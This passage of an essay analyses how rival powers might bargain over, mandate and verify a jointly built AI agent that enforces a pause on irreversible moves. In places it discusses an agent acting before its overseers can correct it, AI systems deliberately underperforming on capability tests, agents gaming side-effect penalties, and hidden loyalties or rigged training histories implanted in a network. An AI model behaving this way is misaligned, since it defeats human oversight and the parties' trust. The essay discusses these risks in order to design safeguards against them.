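which is highest at 13.5, when t is one quarter. A then expects 7 and B expects 4.5. A's lead has earned it an extra point, and cost B a point and a half, without A ever using it.

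A fixed weight is not enough to make the agent choose this bargain. At w = 0.6 the agent is indifferent between X, Z and every lottery between them, and at any other weight it picks something else. Critch lists this as a gap in the theory, because the weights narrow the choice to a stretch of the edge without determining a point on it, and some points on that stretch may leave a party worse off than its fallback.

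The parties can close the gap by choosing the weight at random. For example, they could give the agent a weight of 0.5 with probability three quarters and 0.7 with probability one quarter. They should draw the weight only after both have handed over their power. Otherwise the loser could ignore the result, as in Dai's die roll.

Randomising may also help to explain Dai's 2008 report that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a third that was rational by the same standard. Rivals might insist on a lottery between two outcomes because it seems fair, but an agent that maximises an expected score never ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes.

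### A rival rule

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the best-known alternative to Nash's rule. Under their rule, each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its fallback.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also selects Z when both fallbacks are zero, since each party could gain at most 10 and both get 6. If A's fallback is 4, A could gain at most 6 and B at most about 7.3. Each then gains about 55 per cent of its maximum, which leaves A with 7.3, including its fallback of 4, and B with 4.0. A would therefore argue for this rule, and B for Nash's.

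The two rules treat irrelevant alternatives differently. Suppose both fallbacks are zero and an engineer discovers that plan Y is impossible. Nash's rule still picks Z, because nobody was going to carry out Y anyway. Under the rival rule, the most B could gain falls from 10 to 6, and the bargain shifts to about 7.1 for A and 4.3 for B. Some people will find this shift absurd, while others will think B's claim was stronger when it could gain up to 10.

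There are many other rules. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a family that includes Nash's as an extreme case. Under these rules, an arbitrator consults several inequality-averse experts and goes by the most favourable evaluation. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which norm a society could most easily sustain when people can impose some other outcome at a cost. The answer might be Nash's rule, Kalai and Smorodinsky's or an equal split of the money, depending on the technological assumptions.

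The rivals would therefore have to bargain over which bargaining rule to use. In the example, though, the choice of rule affects the scores less than the fallback does. Changing the rule shifts A's score by 0.3 and B's by about 0.5, while raising A's fallback from 0 to 4 under Nash's rule shifts A's score by 1 and B's by 1.5.

### Threats and exaggeration

A party can improve its terms by raising its own fallback or by lowering its rival's. Suppose both fallbacks start at zero, and A builds a weapon that it promises to use if the talks fail. Using it would lower A's payoff by 1 and B's by 6, so the fallbacks become −1 and −6. Nash's rule now gives X a one-in-eight chance, and A expects 6.5 instead of 6 while B expects 5.25. A gains from the threat even though carrying it out would hurt A too, provided B believes it.

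In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his bargaining theory to situations in which the players can make threats. This implies that while rivals negotiate a pause, a faster chip programme or a better weapon would gain either side a larger share of the future. Negotiations meant to stop a race could therefore speed it up until the parties sign.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor looks for bargaining rules that reward threats less. Usually, each player picks a strategy to follow if there is no agreement, and playing these strategies against each other determines the fallbacks. Diffractor suggests some gentler fallbacks but warns readers not to treat the problem as solved.

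The parties could calculate the bargain from a fallback that neither can influence, such as a coin toss to decide whose favourite plan the agent carries out. In the example, this gives both parties a fallback of 5, and Nash's rule picks Z whatever weapons they have. They could also base the fallback on their strength at some past date, so that later arms building would not improve their terms. Either rule would remove part of the incentive for an arms race, but a party that expects to win a war has little reason to accept an even coin toss, and it can still leave the negotiations.

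Parties can also lie. Critch notes that a party may exaggerate its fallback to get a higher weight. If A's true fallback is 0 but it persuades B that it is 4, A gets 7 instead of 6. Inspectors might catch this lie by counting A's chips, but a lie about A's values would be harder to catch. Suppose A claims that the compromise is worth only 4.5 to it. Nash's rule then gives X a one-in-eleven chance, and A's true expected score rises to about 6.4.

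The lie can backfire. If A claims that Z is worth only 3, the compromise appears worse than a coin toss between X and Y, so the rule chooses the coin toss and both parties get a true expected score of 5. A party that isn't sure what its rival will report might therefore be wise to tell the truth, but that incentive is a weak safeguard when the long-term future is at stake.

With three or more parties, some could build a joint agent and leave the others out. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, keep Nash's product but treat what a coalition could get alone as a constraint on the bargain, rather than as a fallback to subtract. Suppose three parties with fallbacks of zero are dividing 12 units, and A and B could secure 7 without C. An equal split already gives the pair 8, so the threat changes nothing. If A and B could secure 10 without C, the split would have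 to give them at least 10, leaving C with at most 2. Smaller powers therefore have reason to worry about how well the two largest cooperate.

### Whether bargaining is the harder problem

A contributor to a forum discussion of joint construction divided every conflict into a bargaining problem, which is choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome to aim for, and an enforcement problem, which is preventing cheating. The contributor thought enforcement would be easy enough for AIs once they had solved bargaining, because most imaginable methods, such as inspecting source code, lead to the same outcomes. Bargaining seemed much harder to the contributor. People had tried many times to find a fair way to choose an outcome, and the hardest part was distinguishing bargaining from extortion.

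Dai answered a similar claim in 2019. He asked for cases in which difficulty with bargaining was the main obstacle to cooperation, and the examples in reply were children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. Dai thought enforcement was usually the larger problem. Better bargaining would not cut the agency costs of big companies, for instance, because nobody can enforce an agreement that everyone will stop shirking. Academics chase publications partly because a university can enforce a rule that rewards papers much more easily than one that rewards work on important problems.

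He added that AIs might bargain better than people do. If they have utility functions and could inspect them, they could feed them into a formal rule such as Nash's. Even without that, he expected coordination to become much easier just because agreements would be easier to enforce.

Dai seems to be right about ordinary cooperation, where the parties can accept rough terms because they can renegotiate later, but in a merger of values they set the terms only once. Dai's argument still has some force here, however. When failure gives both parties 0, even a bad bargain, such as 7 for A and 4.5 for B, is better for B than no bargain, though B can safely accept it only if it trusts the enforcement.

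The contributor's confidence about enforcement has aged less well, since inspecting a large neural network's code does not reveal what it will do.

### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's result assumes that the parties agree about how the world works, but rivals often don't. One government may expect its economic system to win out within 20 years, while the other expects the opposite.

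Critch and Russell prove that in this case no fixed weight is enough. A Pareto-optimal agent has to judge each plan's value to a party by that party's own beliefs, and it has to shift the weights as it learns. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability which that party had given to the observation in advance, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If o stands for everything the agent has observed, A's weight becomes

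w × P_A(o) / [w × P_A(o) + (1 − w) × P_B(o)].

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the agent may or may not see a signal before it chooses a plan. A thinks the probability of the signal is 0.8, and B thinks it is 0.2.

| What the agent observes | A's new weight | B's new weight | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | 0.8 | 0.2 | X |
| No signal | 0.2 | 0.8 | Y |

A believes it has an 80 per cent chance of getting X, and B believes it has an 80 per cent chance of getting Y, so each expects a score of 8. In advance, both prefer this gamble to a guaranteed 6 from plan Z. But a single observation ends the compromise, and either A or B then gets nothing.

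Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet between two people on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important decision on the answer, but it matters a good deal to the person holding the stakes. Similarly, the signal doesn't have to be related to any of the three plans.

Critch and Russell give the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each scores a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, both expect 27, compared with 20 from an even split. Critch and Russell check every fixed weighting of the two people's scores and show that none gives both Alice and Bob 27.

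They hope that results like this will make shared AI systems more attractive than separate ones. If two nations can't agree on a policy for a joint system, they may race to build rival systems, with less time to make either system safe. A deal that offers each side 8 is easier to defend at home than one that offers 6. Critch goes further and argues that the parties "must" accept shifting weights, because otherwise they would pass up something they both want.

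That argument is weaker than it looks, because the two parties' beliefs cannot both be accurate. Together they expect 16 points from a policy that can produce only 10, while the compromise, plan Z, would reliably produce 12. An outsider who gave the signal a probability of one half would expect the policy to yield 5 points for each party, and would advise both to choose plan Z. The policy is Pareto-optimal only when each party's prospects are measured by its own beliefs.

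### Small disagreements over a long pause

Milder disagreements also add up. Suppose A gives each of a series of signals a probability of 0.55, B gives each 0.45, and both regard the signals as independent. After one signal appears, A's weight is 0.55, and the agent would still choose Z. After two, it is 0.599, just below the threshold. After three, it is about 0.65, and the agent would choose X. If the agent watched for 100 signals and saw 55 of them, A's weight would be about 0.88. An agent that guards a pause for decades would make far more than 100 observations.

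B can limit its losses by being less sure of itself. If B gives A's whole picture of the world even a 10 per cent chance of being correct, then B's probability for any series of observations is at least a tenth of A's, so A's weight can't rise from 0.5 to more than about 0.91. That is still well above 0.6. To be certain of keeping the compromise, B would have to give A's picture a probability of at least two thirds, which would mean that the two hardly disagreed.

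The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. Critch admits that this is unrealistic when one side has information that the other lacks. B's confidence might then reflect something in B's intelligence files, and A might accept a lower weight in return for seeing them. Critch calls for a procedure to handle such trades but does not provide one.

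### The FrozenLake experiments

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), built a simple agent of this kind and tested it in FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent walks across ice towards a goal. They gave the world two goals, one for each party. Party 1 believed that every move would succeed, while Party 2 believed that one move in five would fail and send the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The researchers computed a policy from these beliefs and ran it in both kinds of world.

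In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for party 2's goal in the top right corner. At the ninth frame, after eight successful moves in a row, it turned towards party 1's goal. Under party 2's beliefs, such a run had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, while under party 1's beliefs it was certain. The eight moves had multiplied the odds in party 1's favour by about six.

In the slippery world, the agent's first move went wrong. Party 1 had given that outcome a probability of zero, so Party 1's weight fell to zero, and no later observation could raise it. A government would take the same risk if it told a joint agent that it was certain of something.

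Desai and colleagues also wanted to know when the losing party would realise it had lost, because it might then be tempted to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each point along the agent's path, using the loser's beliefs, to estimate the reward the loser still expected. Party 2 remained hopeful until its estimate dropped sharply at the ninth frame, while Party 1 realised it had lost after a single slip.

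The parties in this experiment were sets of assumptions and could not quit, but the result still bears on the handover. If B has kept enough power to secure even a score of 1 by fighting, then as soon as the signal appears it will prefer fighting to plan X, which gives it nothing. A bet of this size therefore needs stronger enforcement than the compromise it replaces.

The conference reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* liked the theory more than the experiment. One wanted tests in other environments, including ones where the agent cannot see everything. Another doubted that people would accept the agent's policy, because people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. The same reviewer pointed out that parties may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely.

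Critch warned that parties might misstate their beliefs, and in the three-plan example a party does gain by misstating them. A third reviewer was later more hopeful, suggesting that the weights reward honesty because a party gains by supplying a model that predicts well. But if the parties have agreed on equal starting weights, A can do better by reporting a probability of 0.45 for the signal when it believes 0.8. If the signal comes, A's weight rises to 0.69 and the agent still chooses X. If it doesn't, A's weight falls only to 0.41, and the agent chooses Z instead of Y. Under its true beliefs, A expects 9.2 from this report, compared with 8 from an honest one. B expects only 4.8, so it would want to renegotiate the starting weights as soon as it saw A's report. The parties would therefore have to settle the weights and the stated beliefs together, and each side would be suspicious of both.

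### Dai's doubt about the theorem

When a commenter brought up Critch's result in the 2019 exchange, Dai doubted that it would apply to every kind of agent. He suggested that AIs that expected to merge would adopt a decision procedure that survives merging, so that combining two agents that use it produces another that uses it. He suspected that updateless decision theory, which he had helped to develop, might already be such a procedure. An updateless agent picks the best complete policy from its original standpoint and follows it, without revising its aims as evidence comes in. Dai added that he hadn't spent much time on the question and was setting aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which Critch's paper also ignores.

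Dai may be right about the agent's form, but this need not affect what the agent does. An updateless agent could keep fixed weights of one half and judge whole policies using each party's original beliefs. It would score "X after the signal, Y otherwise" at 8 and "always Z" at 6, so it would make the same bet without changing its weights.

If B were an updateless AI, it would keep judging the policy from its original standpoint and would not want to quit after losing. A government, however, would have to face an election, which might give it a reason to quit.

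Rivals can avoid the bet by instructing the agent to keep to plan Z whatever it observes. By their own estimates, each of them then gives up 2 points out of 8. An impatient party might think that too much to lose, but parties that want a pause because they are unsure of their own judgement have little reason to bet the future on that judgement.

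## Writing a pause on irreversible moves into the mandate

An agent that maximises two parties' merged values will put off an irreversible move when waiting could bring facts that raise its expected score. But it has no reason to wait while the parties reconsider the objective they gave it. If they want it to pause for that, they have to write the pause into its mandate, the statement of what it must do, may do and must not do.

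### Waiting for facts and waiting for people

Suppose a region of space could hold either human habitats or computers that run digital minds, and either use would be permanent. One use is worth 10 and the other 2, but nobody yet knows which, so choosing now is worth 6 on average. Waiting for the answer loses 1 in either case. The region is then worth 10 if the pause holds, and 0 if the pause breaks and a rival takes it. If p is the chance that the pause holds, waiting is worth 10p − 1, so it is better than choosing now only when p is above 0.7.

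Economists first studied this kind of choice in conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered permanent development, such as logging a redwood forest, when the authorities cannot yet assess its costs and benefits. They argued that it is worth giving up something to wait for the missing information. Claude Henry reached a similar result that year.

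The value of that information is known as quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as a difference:

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

Here B₀ and B₁ are the future benefits of the two choices, and E is the expected value. The first term is the benefit a decision-maker expects if it chooses after learning the answer, and the second is the benefit it expects if it chooses on present information. In the space example, the difference is 10 − 6, or 4. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this difference from the net value of postponing the decision, which here is 3 because waiting subtracts 1 even if the pause is certain to hold.

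A joint agent can do the same calculation. If the open question is factual, such as whether the habitats would be stable, it will wait. But suppose the parties are undecided about whether digital minds matter morally. When they write down their utility functions, their uncertainty gives each use an expected score of 6. The agent then has nothing to learn about either use. Waiting is worth 5 to it and acting is worth 6, so it starts building at once.

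A party could prevent this by giving a high score to futures it chose after deliberating. The merged objective would then include its wish for a pause, but only at the weight the party won in bargaining.

Alternatively, the parties could tell the agent to pursue whatever they would endorse after deliberating. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) stresses that learning values is quite different from learning facts. This instruction would partly remove the distinction, because the parties' eventual verdict would be a fact that the agent can wait to learn.

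However, the agent may not need to wait for them to reach it. If it assigns probability c to knowing which use they would choose, acting now is worth 10c + 2(1 − c), compared with 9 for waiting through a pause that is sure to hold, so it would act without them once c rose above 0.875. This is harmless if the agent started with sound assumptions about how the parties' choices reveal their values, since they would probably get what they were going to choose anyway, and sooner. If it didn't, more evidence could make it confident of the wrong answer, and it would act before anyone could correct it.

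The parties could avoid relying on predictions by tying the objective to a decision they actually make. But an agent that scores well when they approve of its work might steer them towards approving something easy.

A safer approach is to make the pause a restriction on what the agent may do or allow that applies regardless of its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some support for this by describing conditions under which a safe objective for a capable agent would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people really want. A restriction may need less information, because it only has to identify the moves that would end the deliberation.

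The pause also has to give the parties a chance to learn. Fisher points out that postponing a decision has no value if the parties learn nothing in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that the original argument for waiting assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the argument for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

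Some questions about the long-term future may be like this, since nobody can find out what a society of digital minds is like without creating one. The mandate should therefore permit small trials that the parties can end, along with the research and public argument that might change their minds. If neither side has revised an opinion or an estimate after ten years, the parties are accepting the drawbacks of delay for little benefit.

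The parties should also consider how long an answer will take. If the pause has a 1 per cent risk of breaking each month, the chance that it survives falls below 0.7 after three years. Parties with no better commitment device should wait only for answers they expect before then.

### A list or a general test

The simplest way to write the restriction is to list forbidden moves, such as launching probes beyond the solar system. Another candidate for the list comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which counts it as lock-in if many groups set out to colonise space in different directions and make global coordination permanently impossible.

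With a list of banned moves, both sides know what they are signing, and the agent has relatively little to interpret. But negotiators can only ban moves they can imagine, and their researchers keep inventing new ones. A sign of this problem would be a growing number of complaints about moves that both publics regard as permanent but the agent has to allow because they aren't listed. Parties may also start investing heavily in activities just outside the listed ones.

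A general test for irreversibility could cover moves that nobody foresaw, but it is hard to write. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in a sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Somebody who plays tennis instead of working cannot get the afternoon back. So a ban on irreversible moves would forbid everything unless it specified how serious and how hard to reverse an effect must be.

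Sunstein gives two reasons to worry about irreversible harm. The first is the loss of flexibility, which quasi-option value measures. The second is that some things, such as a species, are unique, and no amount of another good is equivalent to them. The second reason is difficult for rivals because they may disagree about what is unique. One government might regard a sacred site as irreplaceable while the other regards it as a suitable place for a launch pad.

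Agreed thresholds would make the test more precise. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI agents' actions, offers a useful model. Its definition of a side effect covers changes to designated parts of the world, such as ledgers or legal commitments, that the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse by itself within time and cost limits set in a contract.

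A mandate would have to base reversibility on what the other parties can undo, because A's ability to undo a move does not help B if A does not want to use it. A move might count as reversible if the other parties could restore their earlier position within five years, for less than 1 per cent of their annual output and without help from the party that made the move. These figures are illustrative, but negotiators can argue about figures more easily than about the word "irreversible".

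Much remains to argue about even then, as recent work on office software shows. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort AI agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. Exact restoration has three conditions: somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the person responsible can restore it without anyone else's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Under the third condition, deleting a published secret does not undo its publication. The same applies to weapon designs.

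Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 software tools, and then one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the originals and 67 were more cautious. Some of the differences were about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. Still, these questions arise even over file edits, so two hostile governments can expect them over orbital factories.

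Reversing a move can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a file from a saved copy could erase changes a colleague had made since. A settlement on disputed land raises the same problem on a larger scale. An agent could order the settlement removed in the first month, but after 20 years removal would mean evicting people who were born there.

Compensating for an action is less good than reversing it. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks AI agents' actions in advance, gives partial credit to an action if a later one can compensate for it, and none to an action that irreversibly uses something up. Partial credit might be reasonable in a trade dispute, but not for a move that would leave the injured party unable to collect compensation.

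The parties would soon notice if the test were too strict, because applications would pile up and they would ask for exemptions for ordinary business. They might not notice that it was too loose until somebody needed to reverse something. To check for this, they could try reversing a sample of the moves that the agent had classed as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi found an error of this kind through their own tests. They had rated a command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, as fully restorable, but the documented way of undoing it did not restore an unfinished merge of two versions.

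### Attempts to measure what an action rules out

Researchers have also tried to replace the legal wording with a formula. In early versions, an agent lost points for making its starting state unreachable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that an agent that has already broken one vase has incurred the full penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more.

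Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R′(s) − R(s), 0)

N is the number of possible states, R(s) is how easily the agent can reach state s after acting, and R′(s) is how easily it could have reached s from a baseline. If there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and an action completely rules out three, the penalty is 0.3. The agent subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a chosen factor, from its reward.

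An agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi. A joint agent with that baseline might try to prevent a party's citizens from changing their constitution.

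The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline by rewarding an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because it is penalized for differences from the baseline, in which the vase breaks. Similarly, an agent that had prevented a war could reduce its penalty by letting something equally destructive happen.

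Krakovna and colleagues got better results when they compared each action with doing nothing at that step and then worked out the delayed effects. In their simulations, combining this baseline with relative reachability avoided all three problems. They did not claim to have solved the problem of side effects, and the simulated worlds were deliberately simple.

A joint agent could not rely on this measure to enforce a pause, because the measure never penalizes doing nothing. If A launched its probes while the agent stood by, the agent would still get a perfect score. The measure limits only the harm that the agent itself causes, so the mandate would need a separate duty to stop others from making irreversible moves. It also penalizes irreversible effects without forbidding them, so a large enough reward would outweigh the penalty.

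A related measure, attainable utility, may suit the parties better. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of possible goals, rather than counting states. The parties could list the values they might hold after deliberating, which would give the agent a reason to keep all of them achievable.

The parties would need to watch how the agent combined the scores. Suppose the list has four values, each achievable to a level of 10, and a move reduces one of them to 2. The average loss across the four values is 8/4, or 2. If a party that favours the move had padded the list to 100 values, the same loss would average only 0.08. The agent could instead use the largest loss to any value, but a party could then block almost any move by adding an extreme value to the list.

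*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops this approach, which researchers call attainable utility preservation. Its method adjusts the strength of the penalty as results come in and formally bounds how often violations occur. That could be useful for routine decisions, but a guaranteed rate of one violation in 1,000 decisions would be poor protection for a pause, because the first violation might leave nobody able to adjust the penalty.

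Redesigning the moves so that they can be undone may be more promising. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that the share of an agent's work that is reversible limits its flexibility. If 90 per cent of the steps in a task are reversible, a job with 200 steps will include on average at least 20 that are hard or impossible to undo when the instructions change. The paper recommends making actions reversible by default and postponing irreversible steps. Rivals could, for example, lease land instead of selling it, or build spacecraft that an inspector could recall.

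### Vetoes, speed limits and reserves

The parties could avoid defining irreversibility by giving each of them a veto. Any party could then block a move that it considered permanent, including one that would destroy something only it valued. To use its veto well, a party would have to hear about the move in time. US environmental law offers a precedent for such notice by requiring federal agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed project would involve. Sunstein notes that courts have insisted that this assessment come before the commitment.

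Vetoes become less practical as parties join. If each party independently objects to 5 per cent of proposals, two parties let through about 90 per cent, but 20 parties let through only about 36 per cent. A party can also use its veto as a bargaining chip. If a government keeps withdrawing its objections in return for unrelated trade concessions, it is probably objecting in order to get them. The mandate could let a single party delay a move for a year and require support from others to block it for longer.

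Many moves are irreversible only because a rival cannot respond in time. A speed limit on AI development gives the rival more time. In the fictional scenario from 2026 that divides space 50/25/25, the jointly built AI eventually enforces such a limit in place of a complete ban.

The main difficulty is deciding what to limit. A cap on training operations becomes looser as methods improve. A cap on measured abilities would avoid this problem, provided AI systems did not deliberately do badly on the tests. A failing limit might show up in exercises where one side simulates a sudden attempt to seize power and the other tries to stop it. If the time available to respond keeps shrinking while every system remains officially under the cap, the cap limits the wrong thing.

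The limit would also slow research that could help the parties deliberate. They would have to decide whether the limit applied to the joint agent. If the agent could not improve while the parties did, it might lose the ability to restrain them. If only the agent could improve, its lead over them would keep growing.

Holding resources in reserve is easier to check. The agent could, for instance, let the parties use the inner solar system and keep everything beyond it untouched until the pause ended. The parties would still have room to grow and run trials, and most of the disputed resources would remain available.

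The parties should fix their shares of the reserve, or a rule for setting them, when they sign, so that nobody can gain a larger share by building up strength during the pause. Fixed shares would not help if one party could seize the whole reserve on the last day of the pause. A sudden expansion of launch sites that had no permitted use would be a warning sign that a party was planning to do this.

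A reserve also leaves out many things that matter. Nobody can set aside a political system or the upbringing of the next generation, and a party could permanently change both without using any of the reserved asteroids.

### Permanent change without a forbidden move

Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. Suppose scientists propose to wipe out a malaria-carrying mosquito species with a gene drive, a genetic change engineered to spread through a wild population. The release might be impossible to reverse, but people would also die of malaria while the parties deliberated. Sunstein (2003) objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because every option carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks would forbid every option, including inaction.

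A narrow definition of an irreversible move avoids some of these conflicts. If the mandate covers only changes to who holds power or which values shape the long-term future, the agent can leave the mosquito decision to ordinary politics. Other cases would remain, such as a small nation whose language and way of life will die out unless someone intervenes permanently. The parties could tell the agent to choose whichever option keeps more of their possible future values achievable. They could also require it to publish a record of the losses caused by each delay. If the record repeatedly omitted such losses when the news reported them, the agent would be treating inaction as harmless.

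Power can also shift slowly during the pause. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 5 per cent a year while the other grows by 3 per cent, the first will be 78 per cent larger after 30 years. Their bargaining positions will have changed substantially, even though neither party will have done anything that a list or a veto would normally cover.

The parties could detect such a shift by monitoring forecasts as well as moves. Forethought defines lock-in as an event that leaves far fewer likely outcomes for an important feature of the long-term future. If independent forecasters raised their estimate of the chance that A's values would prevail from 50 to 90 per cent, the parties would have reason to investigate, even if nobody had broken a rule.

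The forecasts could also change for a good reason, such as A persuading B. The investigators would have to find out whether people had changed their minds freely or had lost the power to choose differently. That would be hard to judge if AI systems had done most of the persuading.

A third possibility is a series of moves that each look reversible. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study risks in which the damage depends on accumulated exposure, as it does with asbestos or carbon dioxide. A party could wear down its rival's security in the same way. If each move removed 1 per cent of the rival's remaining ability to respond, a test that ignored anything below 2 per cent would pass every move, and after 100 moves the rival would have about 37 per cent of its original ability left.

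The remedy is to test the combined effect of an agent's actions. Waghmare and Sufi tried a simple version, in which an agent that has read data needs approval to send anything to an unapproved destination. In recordings of 29 successful attacks on AI agents, this rule would have paused the harmful action for approval in all 29. A rule that checked only whether each action read or changed something would have done so in 18. All of the improvement came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

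The agent needs a fixed starting point to measure a total, and a fixed starting point led the simulated agent to take away the customer's sushi. The parties could limit the damage by measuring only a few quantities from that point, such as each side's share of computing power and its ability to withstand an attack, and letting everything else change freely. An agent that opposed elections, migration or ordinary economic growth because they altered the balance would be applying the fixed starting point too widely.

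### Who ends the pause

Somebody must have the authority to declare the deliberation finished. Forethought describes an institution whose values can change only through certain people's decisions. A pause could work the same way, with the agent maintaining it under any pressure until the people named in the mandate decide to end it. The drafters would need to say who replaces those people when they die or lose office. If one of the parties is an AI, the drafters should also give it a fixed number of votes, because it could otherwise gain more by copying itself.

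A fixed end date needs no decision, but both sides would prepare for the day, and the race the pause was meant to prevent might resume some years before it. If every party must agree to end the pause, any one of them can prolong it. The faster-growing economy in the earlier example could refuse for 30 years and then consent once it was 78 per cent larger. A party that likes the present state of the world could refuse for ever, and a permanent pause would itself decide the long-term future. If a majority of three or more parties could end the pause, they could do so when it suited them and leave the others exposed.

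Staged release might reduce these problems. The parties could require unanimous agreement to end the pause early, but after an agreed date the agent would release 1 per cent of the reserve each year according to their fixed shares. A party that kept refusing could then delay its rivals' access to the reserve but not block it entirely, and nobody would have a single deadline to race towards. The parties would still lose some flexibility every year, since they could not recover what they had used.

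Letting the agent decide when the pause ends would bring back the earlier difficulty, even though it could follow the whole debate and would have less stake in the result than either party. The agent would be judging what the parties would endorse, so it could end the pause as soon as it believed it could predict their answer. If they were still deliberating, they would have good reason to object.

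## Building the agent so that neither side can rig it

Once the rivals agree on a mandate, they have to build an agent that follows it, and each will suspect the other of trying to make it follow something else. Their main fear is a hidden loyalty, which is an AI system's concealed disposition to serve one party, or itself, against its stated mandate. An agent with a hidden loyalty to A might uphold the pause for 20 years and then ignore A's new launch sites.

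Dai expected the parties to check the agent while they built it. Today the agent would probably be a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The parties would therefore have to check what goes into training and how the training is done, as well as the finished agent.

| Stage | What each side must see | What it can check today | What it must take on trust |
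|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Every word, in both languages | That both sides hold the same text | That training will produce the behaviour the text describes |
| Data | Every document, and the order of use | That nobody has changed the approved collection | That no document has a hidden purpose |
| Code | All the training software | What the code does, by reading and running it | The tools that translate it for the chips |
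| Hardware | Designs, factories and finished chips | Who has had access to the building | That the chips contain no hidden circuits |
| Training run | Saved states of the network | Parts of the run, by repeating them | The parts that nobody repeats |
| Tests | The network's weights as well as its answers | Behaviour in the situations tested | Behaviour everywhere else |
| Sealed weights | The final file and every copy | That the file has not changed | That nobody has kept a secret copy |

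### Specification, data and code

Leading developers already train their models on written specifications, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), explains the practice. A network first learns to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge and the ability to imitate many kinds of author. Other AI systems then help to train it until it has memorised the specification and can reason carefully about its rules.

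The rivals would write their mandate into a document of this kind. They should check most carefully the part that specifies whose orders the agent obeys. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company's specification is vague about this but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A small group there could secretly add instructions that made the AIs loyal to that group, while the AIs still claimed to obey the company and the government.

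The parties can guard against a last-minute switch by recording a hash of the agreed text. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Hashes of the data and the code would let both sides confirm later that nobody had replaced the approved files.

The data are much harder to approve in the first place. If they contain ten trillion words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 330,000 years to read them all. Reading a random sample would give little protection against a careful cheat. If one document in a million had a hidden purpose, a sample of 100,000 would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one. Both governments would have to trust AI systems to do most of the reading.

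The training code is short enough for engineers on both sides to read. But it may use another AI model to grade the agent's answers, and a grader from A's laboratory could slightly favour answers that suit A. The parties would need to build the grader together first, or check it as carefully as the agent.

They would also have to settle the random choices that training involves. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how a cheat could invent an innocent history for a rigged network. The cheat might pass off weights already close to the rigged ones as a random starting point, or make up data that push the network towards the rigged weights. Their remedy is to fix the order of the data and the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, before training starts. Two rivals could each pick a secret number, exchange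 hashes of the numbers, then reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed that neither could steer.

### Hardware and the people around it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, drawing on 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure things like power use. The remaining three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

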